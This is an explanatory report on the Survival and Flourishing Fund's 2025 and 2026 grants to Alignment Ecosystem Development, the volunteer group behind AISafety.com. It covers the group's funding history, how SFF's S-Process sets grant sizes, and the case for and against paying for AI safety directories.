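# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to Alignment Ecosystem Development, the group behind AISafety.com

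## How Alignment Ecosystem Development began and was paid for before 2025

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) is a small, largely volunteer group that builds and maintains shared online resources for people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Its main site is now AISafety.com, whose homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, offers "curated lists of events, communities, courses, and more". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a "virtual fund" that collects and evaluates applications and recommends grants, which wealthy donors then pay. SFF has recommended two grants to AED, $91,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Both go to AED's fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, Inc., a registered charity that receives and administers grants for projects without charity status.

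Directories, maps, event lists and job lists are field infrastructure. They help people in a field find one another, training and money rather than producing research themselves, and their worth depends on what those people go on to do. AED's founder, who goes by the pseudonym plex, defined the wider activity, fieldbuilding, in *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* (2022) on the forum LessWrong. The definition includes introducing people to AI risk, connecting them with key resources, teaching them the existing literature, supporting those who contribute, and looking after the funding systems. AED has mostly worked on connecting people with resources. Bryce Robertson, who now leads AED, has pointed out that lists of courses, funders or local groups go out of date. Somebody has to keep checking them for as long as they stay online, so the cost of the work recurs.

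### plex and the people who took over

For some years plex did most of the work at his own expense. By autumn 2023 he had spent three years as a "full-time self-funding free agent building resources", according to *12 months funding for 3 people to work full-time*, a proposal that AED's team posted on Manifund, a website where projects publicly ask donors for money. In a later forum comment, plex said that "quite a few years" of self-funded work had led to AISafety.com, the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, AED's volunteer site and AFFINE, a network for theoretical alignment research that has its own SFF grants.

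The map of the AI safety field is a fair example of how these projects began. plex started it, and the organisation Nonlinear paid for it through a bounty, as Hamish acknowledged in the announcement, *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. When a reader asked how the map would be resourced in future, Hamish knew of no plans. AED took on the upkeep, which the bounty had not covered.

Descriptions of AED as run by plex are out of date. In the 2023 proposal, he was already stepping back from management to do research, and he would take none of the money but stay on as an adviser to the new team. Robertson's forum profile now describes him as leading AED. *About us*, a draft page for AISafety.com that was online in April 2026, lists Søren Elverlin as project lead and back-end developer, Robertson as project manager, Melissa Samworth as responsible for product design and front-end development,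 and plex as "Founder, advisor". The most likely explanation for the two lead roles is that Elverlin leads the website, whose domain he bought, while Robertson leads the group that maintains it along with other projects.

### What AED had built

The fullest inventory comes from a fundraising page that Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) put up while the new AISafety.com was still under construction. It divides fifteen projects into AED's own and those of partners. ("EA" in some of the names stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

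| Resource | What it does | Whose it was in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Existential Safety Map | Shows the main organisations, projects and programmes | AED's own |
| AI Safety Training | Lists courses, training programmes and conferences | AED's own, on a database from AI Safety Support |
| AI Safety Communities | Directory of local and online groups | AED's own |
| AI Safety Careers | Overview of organisations for new researchers | AED's own, not yet launched |
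| Grantmakers for AI Alignment | Network of people who give out grants | AED's own |
| EA Domains | List of web domains on reserve for future projects | AED's own |
| AED's volunteer site | Matches volunteers with projects | AED's own |
| Agent Foundations for Superintelligence-Robust Alignment | Online course | AED's own, just launching |
| Flashcard deck | Teaches who is who in the field | AED's own |
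| AI Safety Fundamentals Local Groups | Index of groups that a course provider endorses | AED's, after a handover from Julia Karbing |
| AISafety.com | Central hub for the field | Partner project |
| AISafety.info | Interactive FAQ | Partner project under Rob Miles |
| AI Safety Events | Platform for finding events | Partner project, not yet launched |
| AI Safety Quest | Personal guidance for newcomers | Partner project that AED incubated and advises |
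| EA Gather Town | Virtual coworking space | Partner project |

The division is loose. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, leads AISafety.info, but plex counts the site among the results of his own work. Siao Si Looi, an AED volunteer, worked at AISafety.info and ran the coworking space. Crediting AED with a particular resource, or counting what a grant to AED bought, therefore requires checking who did the work.

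### The 2023 request for three salaries

The Manifund proposal was meant to turn AED from a group of volunteers around one self-funded person into a paid team of three. Besides Looi, the candidates were Bart Jaworski, who had run a small web company and later done alignment research in Oxford, and Rika Warton, who had been volunteering for AED for about six months. They had come together at a hackathon in September 2023 to prototype AISafety.com.

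Each of them would earn $30,000 a year, or $90,000 for the three. Software and travel added $5,000 and a buffer added $10,000, for a subtotal of $105,000. The fiscal sponsor would charge 5% of that, or $5,250, bringing the total to $110,250. The team also set a minimum of $36,750, a third of the target, which would pay for two people for six months. At either funding level, a year of full-time work would cost $36,750, including all expenses. That is very little for web development and editing, and it may have been feasible only because the candidates were used to living cheaply. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, formerly the EA Hotel, had given Looi room and board from January to September and was giving Warton the same for six months from September.

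The team wrote that "AED has received zero funding so far". That seems to be true of the group itself, though other people's money had gone into its work: Nonlinear's bounty for the map, the room and board, a fellowship that paid Looi at AISafety.info, and whatever plex had spent on himself. The team also acknowledged that good resources might be harder to make than it expected and might never reach the people who needed them.

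A commenter, Kabir Kumar, raised a more specific doubt. As far as he knew, AI Safety Careers was not short of money, so he asked how funding would help. plex answered that the site mostly needed writing and editing. Volunteers had made some progress, but a full-time contractor would be much faster, and AISafety.info could use the same text. By this account, money would make up for a shortage of volunteers. The reply holds up fairly well, since the 2024 fundraising page still listed AI Safety Careers as waiting for someone to take on the content. But that also gives Kumar's question some force, because AED had built the site before it had anyone to write for it, and paying a salary would not by itself keep AED from doing the same again.

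The three-person team does not appear to have formed. When AISafety.com launched the following May, its credits listed Jaworski, Warton and Looi among the volunteers, and in its 2024 fundraiser AED again asked for money so that volunteers could take full-time roles. Manifund donors may have given something towards the proposal, but probably well below the target.

### The Long-Term Future Fund grant

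AED's first large grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund paid $99,330 through Ashgro to AED, not to plex. Of this, $66,000 covered a year of stipends for 1.25 full-time posts, and $33,330 covered software, AI safety web domains and other expenses. The stipends work out at $52,800 per full-time post, compared with $30,000 in the Manifund budget, which was for a team more than twice the size. By the time of the grant, Robertson was working on the projects full time as a volunteer and wanted a paid role.

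The payout report covers eleven months and gives no date for the individual grant. The Manifund team had written that it had no other open applications, so the award must have been made between autumn 2023 and the end of March 2024.

The fund manager who investigated the application strongly supported it, but two others who examined it in detail doubted that it met the fund's bar. The fund accepted 159 of 825 applications in that period. Some managers thought AED was taking on too many projects. They also questioned the quality of its output and worried that newcomers who first encountered AI safety through AED's sites might be unimpressed with the field. In AED's favor, the sites helped people orient themselves, and its work had been surprisingly popular.

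Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, was not especially keen on any one project in the bundle, but he had heard of many people who had benefited from AED's support. He believed that good infrastructure work often consists of diffuse help that is hard to see from outside, and gave plex's moderation of Rob Miles's Discord server as an example. This is an odd reason to fund Robertson, because Habryka wanted to continue what AED's leadership had done, and much of that was informal help from one person who had just left management.

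The managers put the grant to a vote, and it passed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leans towards making a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral, on the theory that one person's enthusiasm is better than mild consensus at finding the occasional big success. AED's case fits that rule only loosely, since two managers had looked closely and were unconvinced. The grant is decent evidence that informed people saw value in AED's work, but not that they agreed on how much.

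A later page by Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) lists four "current key projects" instead of the earlier fifteen: AISafety.com, AISafety.info, the agent foundations course and EA Domains. The complaint about spreading too thin may have contributed to this change, or AED may have reached the same view on its own. Much of the reduction is consolidation, because AISafety.com absorbed several of the older lists.

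AED's 2024 fundraiser brought in $13,965 from small donors, about a seventh of the Long-Term Future Fund's grant. In the fundraiser, AED still described itself as having "primarily self-funded for most of our history". EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed it and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

### The launch of AISafety.com

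Elverlin founded AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the AISafety.com domain the next year. AED's volunteers helped him build the site, which went public in May 2024. Elverlin, plex and colleagues wrote in *AISafety.com* (2024) that people who wanted to contribute to AI safety often had trouble finding the right resources, and that the site was meant to be a central hub, a "list-of-lists".

Most of the lists already existed. AED supplied the communities directory, the map, the list of projects, the calendar of events and training, and the underlying list of funders. The job listings came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and the reading guide came from AISafety.info. The new site brought these together in one place. Samworth designed it, a developer called nemo built the back end, and Robertson did quality checks. The credits list eighteen more volunteers, including plex.

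The team wrote in the LessWrong version of *AISafety.com* that it had worked on "a shoestring budget", with Elverlin "paying out of pocket". The team declined donations and asked readers for corrections, suggestions and volunteer time instead. This seems slightly at odds with AED's own fundraiser that year, unless Elverlin paid the site's bills while AED raised money for its people. The Long-Term Future Fund's one-year stipend would have covered the months around the launch, so some of Robertson's work on the site was probably paid, which would put the total cost of the launch above what Elverlin spent.

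The team asked readers to be "brutally honest" about how likely they were to use the site within a year. One who answered at length thought it not very likely, since they already knew many of the resources, but put the chance of sending it to somebody else at 90%. One friendly reader's answer is weak evidence, but it points to a difficulty in raising money for a directory. The people most likely to advise donors are established in the field, and they aren't the ones who need the directory most.

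### SFF's 2024 round

SFF's tables of recommendations for 2022, 2023 and 2024 have no entry for AED. The tables list only successful applicants, so AED may have applied and failed, or may not have applied. The 2024 table does list a $60,000 grant from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn to AI Safety Info, the project behind AISafety.info. The grant was for general support, so it was not tied to a particular piece of work.

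That sum went to AI Safety Info, whose finances were separate from AED's. It is easy to mistake for early SFF money to AED because both projects received money through Ashgro and shared volunteers and content. The Long-Term Future Fund had separately given Miles $121,575 for his videos and other outreach, including building the FAQ. The fund's managers thought his projects outside YouTube were less successful than the videos, but the manager who investigated the grant still rated those projects well above the fund's marginal grants.

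## The SFF grants of 2025 and 2026 and how the sums were reached

AED first appears in SFF's grant tables in 2025, with $91,000 from Jaan Tallinn. He was that round's only Funder, meaning a donor whose money the round allocates. SFF reached the sum using the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), which calculates grants from numerical judgements made by the Funder and by Recommenders, the people who evaluate applications. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that Tallinn created SFF largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands, which would let him tell people so and worry less that anyone who talked to him was really fundraising.

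### How the S-Process works

Applicants use one form to apply to the next round and to request a Speculation Grant, which SFF makes before the round ends. According to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 people called Speculators can approve these grants, from budgets that average around $500,000 each. A Speculation Grant guarantees the applicant a place in the round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

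Speculators have a reason to choose well, because SFF adjusts their budgets according to how highly their grants are rated in the round. In SFF's own example, a Speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant, which is rated as equal in value to $33,000 spent as effectively as the round's best dollar. If Tallinn has decided to return three times that value, the Speculator gets back $99,000, bringing the budget to $249,000. The Speculator doesn't own any of this money and gains only more say over future grants.

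SFF normally deducts the Speculation Grant from the final sum. If an applicant has already received Y dollars and the final sum is Z, SFF recommends a further max(0, Z − Y), so the applicant receives the larger of Y and Z in total.

The Recommenders then evaluate the applications. In 2025 there were twelve Recommenders: six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track, which focused on uses of AI that protect liberty, and three in the Fairness Track, which focused on sharing power over AI and its benefits more widely. Recommenders in every track could fund any eligible application. For each one they entered a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good they thought each further dollar would do. The curves normally slope downwards, since the first dollars pay for the most useful work. A simple curve needs only two numbers, the value of the first dollar and the amount at which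 more money would do no good. The Recommenders discussed the applications and revised their curves during the round.

These numbers can rest on fairly little investigation. Mowshowitz, a Recommender in 2025, worked well beyond the required hours but still relied heavily on heuristics and could not seriously consider every potentially exciting application. He also gave low priority to talent development and to all "meta-level" work, which supports other people's projects, partly because he expected other Recommenders to favor it. AED's directories are clearly meta-level work, but SFF's tables don't show how he or any other individual Recommender rated them.

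The Funder also draws a curve for each Recommender, showing how much he values letting that Recommender allocate each further dollar. The simulation then hands out the money in small increments, which have been $1,000 each in at least some rounds. Each increment goes to the Recommender with the highest current value on the Funder's curves, and then to the application with the highest current value on that Recommender's curves. The simulation then moves down both curves and repeats until the money runs out.

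The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes two further features of the 2025 round. The first is the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that uses the average of all the Recommenders' curves. The second is that the Funder could make some final adjustments. The announcement does not mark which sums Tallinn adjusted, so it is unclear whether AED's $91,000 is exactly what the simulation produced.

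Grants depend on the size of the budget as well as on the Recommenders' opinions, so a project's grant can grow from one year to the next just because SFF has more to give. After the 2025 round, SFF reran the simulation with $5 million and then $15 million of extra money, to suggest grants that other donors could make. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have received another $20,000 in the smaller scenario and $220,000 in the larger one, although no Recommender had changed their mind about it.

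### Why one enthusiast can be enough

An invented example shows how disagreement among Recommenders affects funding. Suppose one of six Recommenders values AED's next dollar at 10 and the other five value it at 1. The Synthetic Mean Recommender uses their average, (10 + 5 × 1) / 6 = 2.5. Suppose other applications use up the money before anything valued below 6 is funded. The first Recommender funds AED, because 10 is above that cutoff. The other five and the Synthetic Mean Recommender give nothing, because their values are below it.

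The enthusiast's curve also determines the sum. If it falls in a straight line from 10 at the first dollar to 0 at $200,000, it reaches the cutoff of 6 at $80,000, and the grant stops there. A vote of the six, or a fund that followed their average opinion, would have given AED nothing. (The real process is messier, since each Recommender has a different amount to allocate and so a different cutoff.)

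The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends its system to generally favor things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and it warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. The risk is that the excited recommender is wrong, because the others can argue with them during the round but can't vote the grant down. The Long-Term Future Fund took a similar risk on AED when it approved the earlier grant over the doubts of two managers.

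Recommenders can publicly disendorse a recommendation afterwards. SFF marks the recommendation with one asterisk if one Recommender does so and two if at least two do. In 2025, Zig Zag Technology got one asterisk and Ovelle Bio got two. AED got none, so no Recommender openly opposed its grant, though most of the panel may have been indifferent.

### The 2025 grant

AED's entry in the 2025 announcement breaks down as follows:

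| Part of the entry | Sum |
|---|---|
| Main Track | $86,000 |
| Freedom Track | $5,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $0 |
| Total | $91,000 |
| Of which already awarded as a Speculation Grant | $10,000 |
| Left to pay after the round | $81,000 |

Almost 95% of the money, $86,000, came through the Main Track. That track had six Recommenders, so the sum could be one person's choice or several people's smaller sums added together. The same is true of the $5,000 from the Freedom Track.

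The zero from the Synthetic Mean Recommender is weak evidence that AED had narrow support, as in the invented example, because 57 of the 88 recommendations in the round had a zero in that place, including some for more than $1 million. The zero could also be a result of the Main Track's grant. Once AED had that money, everyone's estimate of the value of giving it another dollar would have fallen, and so would the average. A simulated evaluator that would have funded AED without that money might then have had no reason to add more. I guess that AED had one or a few supporters in the Main Track and mild approval at best elsewhere, but I can't be sure from the entry alone.

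The Speculation Grant is even less informative. AED's $10,000 was one of the smallest in the round. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organisation, had a $20,000 Speculation Grant and was later recommended for just over $1 million. The Secure AI Project had a $520,000 Speculation Grant, but its final figure in the round was $383,000.

None of AED's money was a Matching Pledge, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises outside donations. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the evaluation. AI Safety Camp, which runs team research projects, had $110,000 of its $200,000 in this form. Not having to raise outside donations probably helped AED a good deal, since its public fundraiser had brought in less than $14,000 the year before.

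The grant was for general support, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. It was small by SFF's standards, since 70 of the 88 recommendations were larger and the average was about $390,000. It was also less than the $110,250 AED's team had sought for three salaries in 2023.

### The 2026 grant

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a Funder. He and Cari Tuna are also the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, by far the biggest funder of AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes the 2026 Main Round as SFF's first with more than one Funder, but SFF's tables show that the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn both funded grants in the second round of 2023.

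The new grant is easy to miss because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists it under "AISafety.com" instead of AED. Its purpose is "General support of AED", so AED can presumably spend it on other projects as well as the website. Ashgro is again the receiving charity, and there is again no Matching Pledge.

The entry names Tallinn and Moskovitz, in that order, and gives two sums, $29,000 and $121,000. The sums follow the order of the names, since the second sums in all the shared entries add up to $29.03 million, exactly the total Manifund reports for Moskovitz in the round. Tallinn's total was $34.10 million.

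Tallinn's part of AED's funding therefore fell from $91,000 to $29,000, even though he gave about as much to the round as he had the year before. There is little evidence in the table that he had lost interest in AED. Moskovitz contributed to 70 of the round's 115 grants and gave more than Tallinn to 46 of them, even counting Tallinn's Matching Pledges. He supplied about 60% of the money across those 70 grants, and 81% for AED.

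The S-Process may explain this. Each dollar a project receives lowers the value of the next, whichever Funder gives it. If Moskovitz's money reached AED early in the simulation, further money from Tallinn would have been worth less. This is speculative, since the table shows only the final sums and not how the two Funders weighted the Recommenders.

The split of the whole round between tracks was very different from what SFF had planned. According to Manifund, the Freedom Track accounted for $31.22 million, against an estimate of $2–4 million. The Main Track came to $13.49 million, the Fairness Track to $8.02 million and the Synthetic Mean Recommender to $10.40 million. SFF's general table divides AED's $150,000 by Funder, not by track, so it does not show whether the Main Track again supplied most of it. The Synthetic Mean Recommender's share of the money rose from about 10% in 2025 to about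 16% in 2026, so the recommenders' average opinion counted for somewhat more. AED may have benefited from that, or it may again have relied on an enthusiastic recommender.

### The two grants together

The two grants come to $241,000, split almost equally between the Funders:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $91,000 | $29,000 | $120,000 |
| Moskovitz | None | $121,000 | $121,000 |
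| Total for AED | $91,000 | $150,000 | $241,000 |
| Size of the round | $34.33 million recommended | $63.64 million expected | |
| AED's share | 0.27% | 0.24% | |

The 2026 round total includes about half a million dollars beyond the $63.13 million that SFF recommended, but AED's share is 0.24% with or without that amount. Not all of the money in these rounds is for AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI funding in the 2025 round at about $29 million, and AED's grant was about 0.31% of that.

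AED's grant grew by 65% between the two rounds, while the total that SFF recommended grew by 84%. If AED had kept its 2025 share of the total, it would have received about $167,000 in 2026. The increase is therefore weak evidence that evaluators thought more highly of AED than before, though it shows that they were willing to fund it again. SFF had already been growing for years. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* list totals of $2.01 million for its round in late 2019 and $19.86 million for its main round in 2024.

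AED's total leaves out two related grantees. AISafety Info (listed as "AI Safety Info" in the 2024 table) has two entries of its own in 2026. AFFINE, the research network that grew out of plex's work, received recommendations of $244,000 in 2025 and $203,000 in 2026.

The table below sets AED's 2026 grant beside those of three other organisations that serve the AI safety field.

| Recipient in 2026 | Tallinn, unconditional | Tallinn, Matching Pledge | Moskovitz | Total |
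|---|---|---|---|---|
| AED | $29,000 | None | $121,000 | $150,000 |
| AISafety Info (two grants) | $81,000 | $26,000 | $81,000 | $188,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $90,000 | $28,000 | $137,000 | $255,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 | $3,682,000 |

AISafety Info is the closest comparison, since it also runs a free website for people entering the field. It received $38,000 more than AED, although $26,000 of its total depends on outside donations. Tallinn gave it considerably more than he gave AED, while Moskovitz gave it less, which makes it harder to argue that either Funder has a general view of such projects.

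Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, received almost 25 times as much as AED. Mowshowitz put Lightcone's marginal costs at about $3 million a year. He also named it his top choice for donations, despite his general wariness of meta-level work, and disclosed long-standing ties to it. The gap between the two grants mostly reflects what the organisations cost to run, and is weak evidence of which makes better use of an extra dollar.

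### What AED has actually received

SFF's tables list recommendations, not payments. SFF cautions that some of the 2025 recommendations might never become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult or time-consuming to arrange, and that details could change.

AED's $10,000 Speculation Grant had almost certainly been paid by the time of the 2025 announcement. Leaving aside grants tied to Matching Pledges, SFF had by then distributed $6.15 million in Speculation Grants towards its recommendations, and only $0.05 million was still pending. The remaining $81,000 was part of $18.42 million that SFF had recommended but not yet paid. It probably arrived too, though the evidence is indirect. Ashgro was due to receive money for seven other recommendations in the round, so a paperwork problem is unlikely to have held up AED's alone, and the general table still listed the full $91,000 a year later.

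The $150,000 is less certain. SFF published the 2026 recommendations on September 30 and planned to pay them before the end of the year, so in early December some or all of AED's money may still have been on its way. Manifund reports that SFF cut the round's total by about $1.4 million within two weeks of publication. On October 3, SFF withdrew its recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth over public statements it found objectionable, after it had paid him a Speculation Grant. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs SFF's operations, had written in September that problems with the round caused delays and left some applications unfunded even though evaluators had recommended them. AED's entry was still in the table after both changes, and nothing suggests that it is at particular risk.

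Even if SFF pays the full $241,000, the team will have slightly less to spend, because Ashgro takes a fee for administering the grants. If the fee is 5%, the share AED's 2023 budget set aside for a fiscal sponsor, it would come to around $12,000 over the two rounds.

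## What the team did in 2025 and 2026, and the case for paying for it

AED spent 2025 and 2026 mostly rebuilding and extending AISafety.com. SFF's grants did not pay for all of this work. The new map of the field came out in April 2025, before SFF announced that year's recommendations, and SFF announced the $150,000 grant after the rest of the work described here was done. The $91,000 grant may have helped pay for the new homepage in autumn 2025, and it probably paid for much of what followed. The draft *About us* page from spring 2026 lists the project's income from SFF as about $100,000 a year.

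### The map and the projects directory

The 2023 map had become a popular reference, and feedback from users persuaded the team to rebuild it with better organisation, usability and visual design. Robertson (2025) announced the new version on April 15 in *Map of AI Safety v2*. It sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories, such as governance, empirical research and podcasts, and has a searchable list of the same data below the map. The team also added a "graveyard" of discontinued projects, so newcomers can check whether somebody has already tried their idea.

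Four days later, a reader asked whether the team had left out Tarbell on purpose. Tarbell was already in the site's list of funders, but the team had left it off the map by mistake, and Robertson added it the same day. Keeping the site's lists consistent with one another evidently takes some manual work.

The map lists more than 340 organisations, "weighted heavily towards the existential-risk end", according to *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 forum post by a communications specialist new to AI safety. That fits the site's stated focus on preventing human extinction, but people mainly worried about bias or surveillance would get a partial view of who works on AI's harms. In 2025, AED added a separate map of more than 100 local groups to help newcomers find the nearest one and established members make contact when they travel.

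The directory of volunteer projects is older than the new map. Project ideas used to be in forum posts that nobody updated and in a database that covered all of effective altruism. AED maintained the AI safety part of that database and moved it to AISafety.com. As far as Robertson knows, nobody maintains the rest. Before adding ideas from some two-year-old posts, he asked the writers what they would change.

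*Volunteer projects* (2026), last updated on March 24, has 34 entries. Half are active, 14 are seeking an owner and three are on hold. Of the 14, six come from one organisation, the Center for Existential Safety, and Robertson is the contact for another four. Some of the projects marked active also need people, including the Alignment Research Dataset, which needs a maintainer, and a chatbot called Stampede, which needs a new developer to take over. Another draft with the same date lists AED's own monthly call for matching volunteers with projects as "Paused". The directory shows where help is missing, but there is no public count of how many projects have found help through it.

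### The new homepage and the 2026 pages

By autumn 2025 the site had ten resource pages. User research had found that many regular visitors knew of only one or two, and often found the others useful when the team showed them. The old site "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user", according to *New homepage for AI safety resources*. The new homepage directs visitors to the pages most relevant to them, and a top menu makes all the pages easier to see. The announcement does not give how many people the team spoke to.

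A spring 2026 preview of the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, is organized by what a visitor might want to do, such as attend an event, join a community or find a job, and some sections feature a recommended option. The recommended funder for medium to large projects is SFF. That is sensible advice given how much SFF gives away, but also a small conflict of interest, because SFF pays for the site. The draft *About us* page discloses the funding.

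AISafety.com added an eleventh page on April 19, 2026. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) presented a toolkit for founders that lists fiscal sponsors, incubators, venture capital firms, articles and tools. The idea came largely from Ryan Kidd, a founder in the field, who kept sending the same resources to people thinking of starting an organisation. By then the site also had a newsletter about funding opportunities.

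In mid-2026 the team rebuilt the listings of events and training. According to *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, the old page gave limited information and was "basically a collection of Airtable embeds", meaning tables pasted in from an online database. The team split the page in two and began adding costs, stipends and how hard each programme is to get into. It also made a list of recurring training programmes, which users had long requested. People who have just missed a deadline can use the list to plan for the next round.

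### How the lists stay current

Anyone can propose an entry through a "Suggest listing" button on each page, and Robertson finds many himself. Many of his forum comments tell people that he has added their course, office or conference to the site. When one reader asked for a feed of the events and training newsletters, Robertson made one.

The team used to make changes as it learned of them. Before the new map came out, it added a schedule of regular checks, which Robertson described as the minimum users could expect:

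| What the team checks | How often |
|---|---|
| New events and training programmes | Twice a week |
| Newly announced dates and changed application deadlines | Every two weeks |
| Whether applications are open or closed | Every two weeks |
| Broken links, on some pages | Every month or every three months |
| Most of the databases, from start to finish | Every three months |
| Active volunteer projects, by asking their owners | Every six months |
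| Job listings | Automatic, from 80,000 Hours |

The newsletter is the best public evidence that this work gets done. *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026) came out in each of the five weeks from mid-May to mid-June. The last four issues each had between five and 17 new listings, with a short description and any deadline. There is less evidence for the quarterly checks. The homepage preview has labels such as "Updated 3 days ago", but one new entry could reset a label even if nobody had looked at the other entries for months.

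SFF's money pays for one full-time and one part-time salary (1.25 posts in total), the same amount of labour the Long-Term Future Fund paid for earlier. More than 30 volunteers help on individual projects, mostly with development, design and user research. The paid staff therefore probably do the frequent checks, while volunteers do more of the upgrades. Some of the upgrade work happens at a yearly hackathon, which the team planned to hold in Blackpool from September 17 to 20, 2026.

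### Evidence of use

AED does not appear to have published any figures for visits, users or outcomes. The only estimate of visits comes from Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates web traffic from outside, which put visits to AISafety.com at 38,800 in October 2025. The average visit lasted 1 minute 34 seconds and covered 1.95 pages, and about 49% of visits ended after a single page. A short visit to a directory can be a success, because the visitor may have found the right link. Similarweb estimated 161,300 visits that month for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. These figures count visits rather than people, and the true figures for a site as small as AISafety.com could be quite different.

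For January 2026, Similarweb gave no total for AISafety.com but estimated 2.01 pages per visit. The team had redesigned the homepage in the meantime, or shortly before, partly to lead people to more pages. The estimates hardly changed, but they are too rough to rule out a real change in pages per visit.

The rest of the evidence is anecdotal. A reader who commented on *Map of AI Safety v2* wasn't sure the map was useful, but said the site's donation guide had led them to make a small donation. Another user felt much more comfortable referring professionals to the site after the redesign. The most informative comment came from a guide at AI Safety Quest, the guidance service that AED incubated. The guide wrote that AISafety.com was the resource they shared most often, and that about a third of their calls could be a guided tour of it. This endorsement isn't independent, because of AED's role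 in the service, but it suggests that the site reaches some people through advisers who already know the field.

### The arguments for funding and the objections

AED's basic argument is that people can't find what already exists. Its *AISafety.com Fundraiser* says the team hears this "a lot". AED has an obvious interest in the claim, but *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* makes it independently, based on its author's experience of a field with seemingly countless organisations and kinds of work. That author had already found a map of organisations, though, and still wanted an overview of the work that needed doing. A newcomer can have a list of 340 organisations and still not know which to approach. AED's user research suggests the same, and the redesign addressed this problem better than another list would have.

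A shared list can also spare many people the same search. *Announcing aisafety.training* argued that the events list, which AED later absorbed, would help people find programmes to apply for without relying on word of mouth, and help organisers avoid clashing dates. AI Safety Support already kept the list for its own career coaching calls, so publishing it let others use work it was already doing. The same reasoning applies to Kidd's suggestion for the founders' page.

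How much time this saves depends on what people would use instead. Other directories exist, and AED's job listings come from one of them. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* covers much of the same material as AED's events and training pages. It refreshes weekly and ranks entries by numerical scores for factors such as topic, source and date. The scores appear under each entry as raw data, which suggests that software produces most of the page. AED covers eleven kinds of resource in one place and has people who answer requests for corrections. This seems a real advantage, but it is weakest for events.

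Chatbots are an obvious objection to funding AED, though none of its critics seems to have raised it. A chatbot with web search can compile a list of funders or courses to suit one person's skills and location, which a public directory can't easily do. AED has considered adding a chatbot to the site. AI can also build on a directory. *Messages, frames and messengers*, for example, used AI to combine two lists that people had put together, AISafety.com's map and a second map of the field. A chatbot may struggle to learn that a local group has stopped meeting if the group never posted the news, whereas AED can write to the organisers. Even so, software could probably take over much of the schedule above. I expect this to weaken the case for paying people to look for new events and dead links more than the case for paying them to do user research and decide what belongs on the site.

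Free public resources also have trouble raising money from their users. Mowshowitz recommends funding things that have no path to revenue, or that would be "importantly tainted" if they had to seek it. A directory fits both descriptions. If training programmes paid for their listings, AED would have a reason to favor the ones that paid most. People who won't pay for something may not value it much, but two of AED's fundraising pages are poor evidence of what users think, because AED seems to have put little effort into them and the team turned down donations when it launched the site. *AISafety.com Fundraiser* was set up to raise money for designers, developers and a content maker, and shows $0 raised, with a next milestone of $100. The second page shows no donors and consists mainly of one sentence repeated three times. AED's main donation page has had at least one supporter, Judd Rosenblatt,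 who called the work "quite neglected".

I find Robertson's point that lists go out of date the most convincing argument. It would be true of any directory, but the old effective altruism database is close to a natural experiment, because AED took responsibility for one part, which is still in use, and the rest seems to have had no maintainer. The first map was at similar risk of decay once its bounty ran out. The 14 volunteer projects without an owner are weaker evidence, since many are ideas that nobody has started. Paying someone doesn't remove the risk, because the site then depends on one or two salaries and therefore on SFF's willingness to renew them.

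A harder objection is that the field may not have room for more people. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued that a lot of talent was going unused because existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to absorb it. He had just started an organisation himself and acknowledged the bias. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* describes the two main routes, technical research and governance, as increasingly competitive. If they are right, a site that brings in more applicants mostly increases competition for the same positions.

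There are two decent replies. The first is that the site can help create more places, as the founders' page tries to do. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that good founders and field-builders multiply the work of others through recruiting and training. He labels the post "hot takes" and declares his own interest. Founding an organisation also takes much more than a list of incubators. The second reply is that more money may be coming. Mowshowitz, though wary of meta-level work, noted that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a lot to give away, which makes it more attractive to expand the pool of people and projects. In both replies, the site's value depends on growth elsewhere in the field.

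### What the money has to achieve

At the 2023 proposal's rate of $36,750 for a full-time year, the $91,000 grant would pay for about 2.5 years of work and the $150,000 grant for about 4.1 years. Current costs are probably higher. If about $100,000 a year covers 1.25 posts plus hosting and other expenses, a full-time year costs around $80,000, and the two grants would pay for about 1.1 and 1.9 years.

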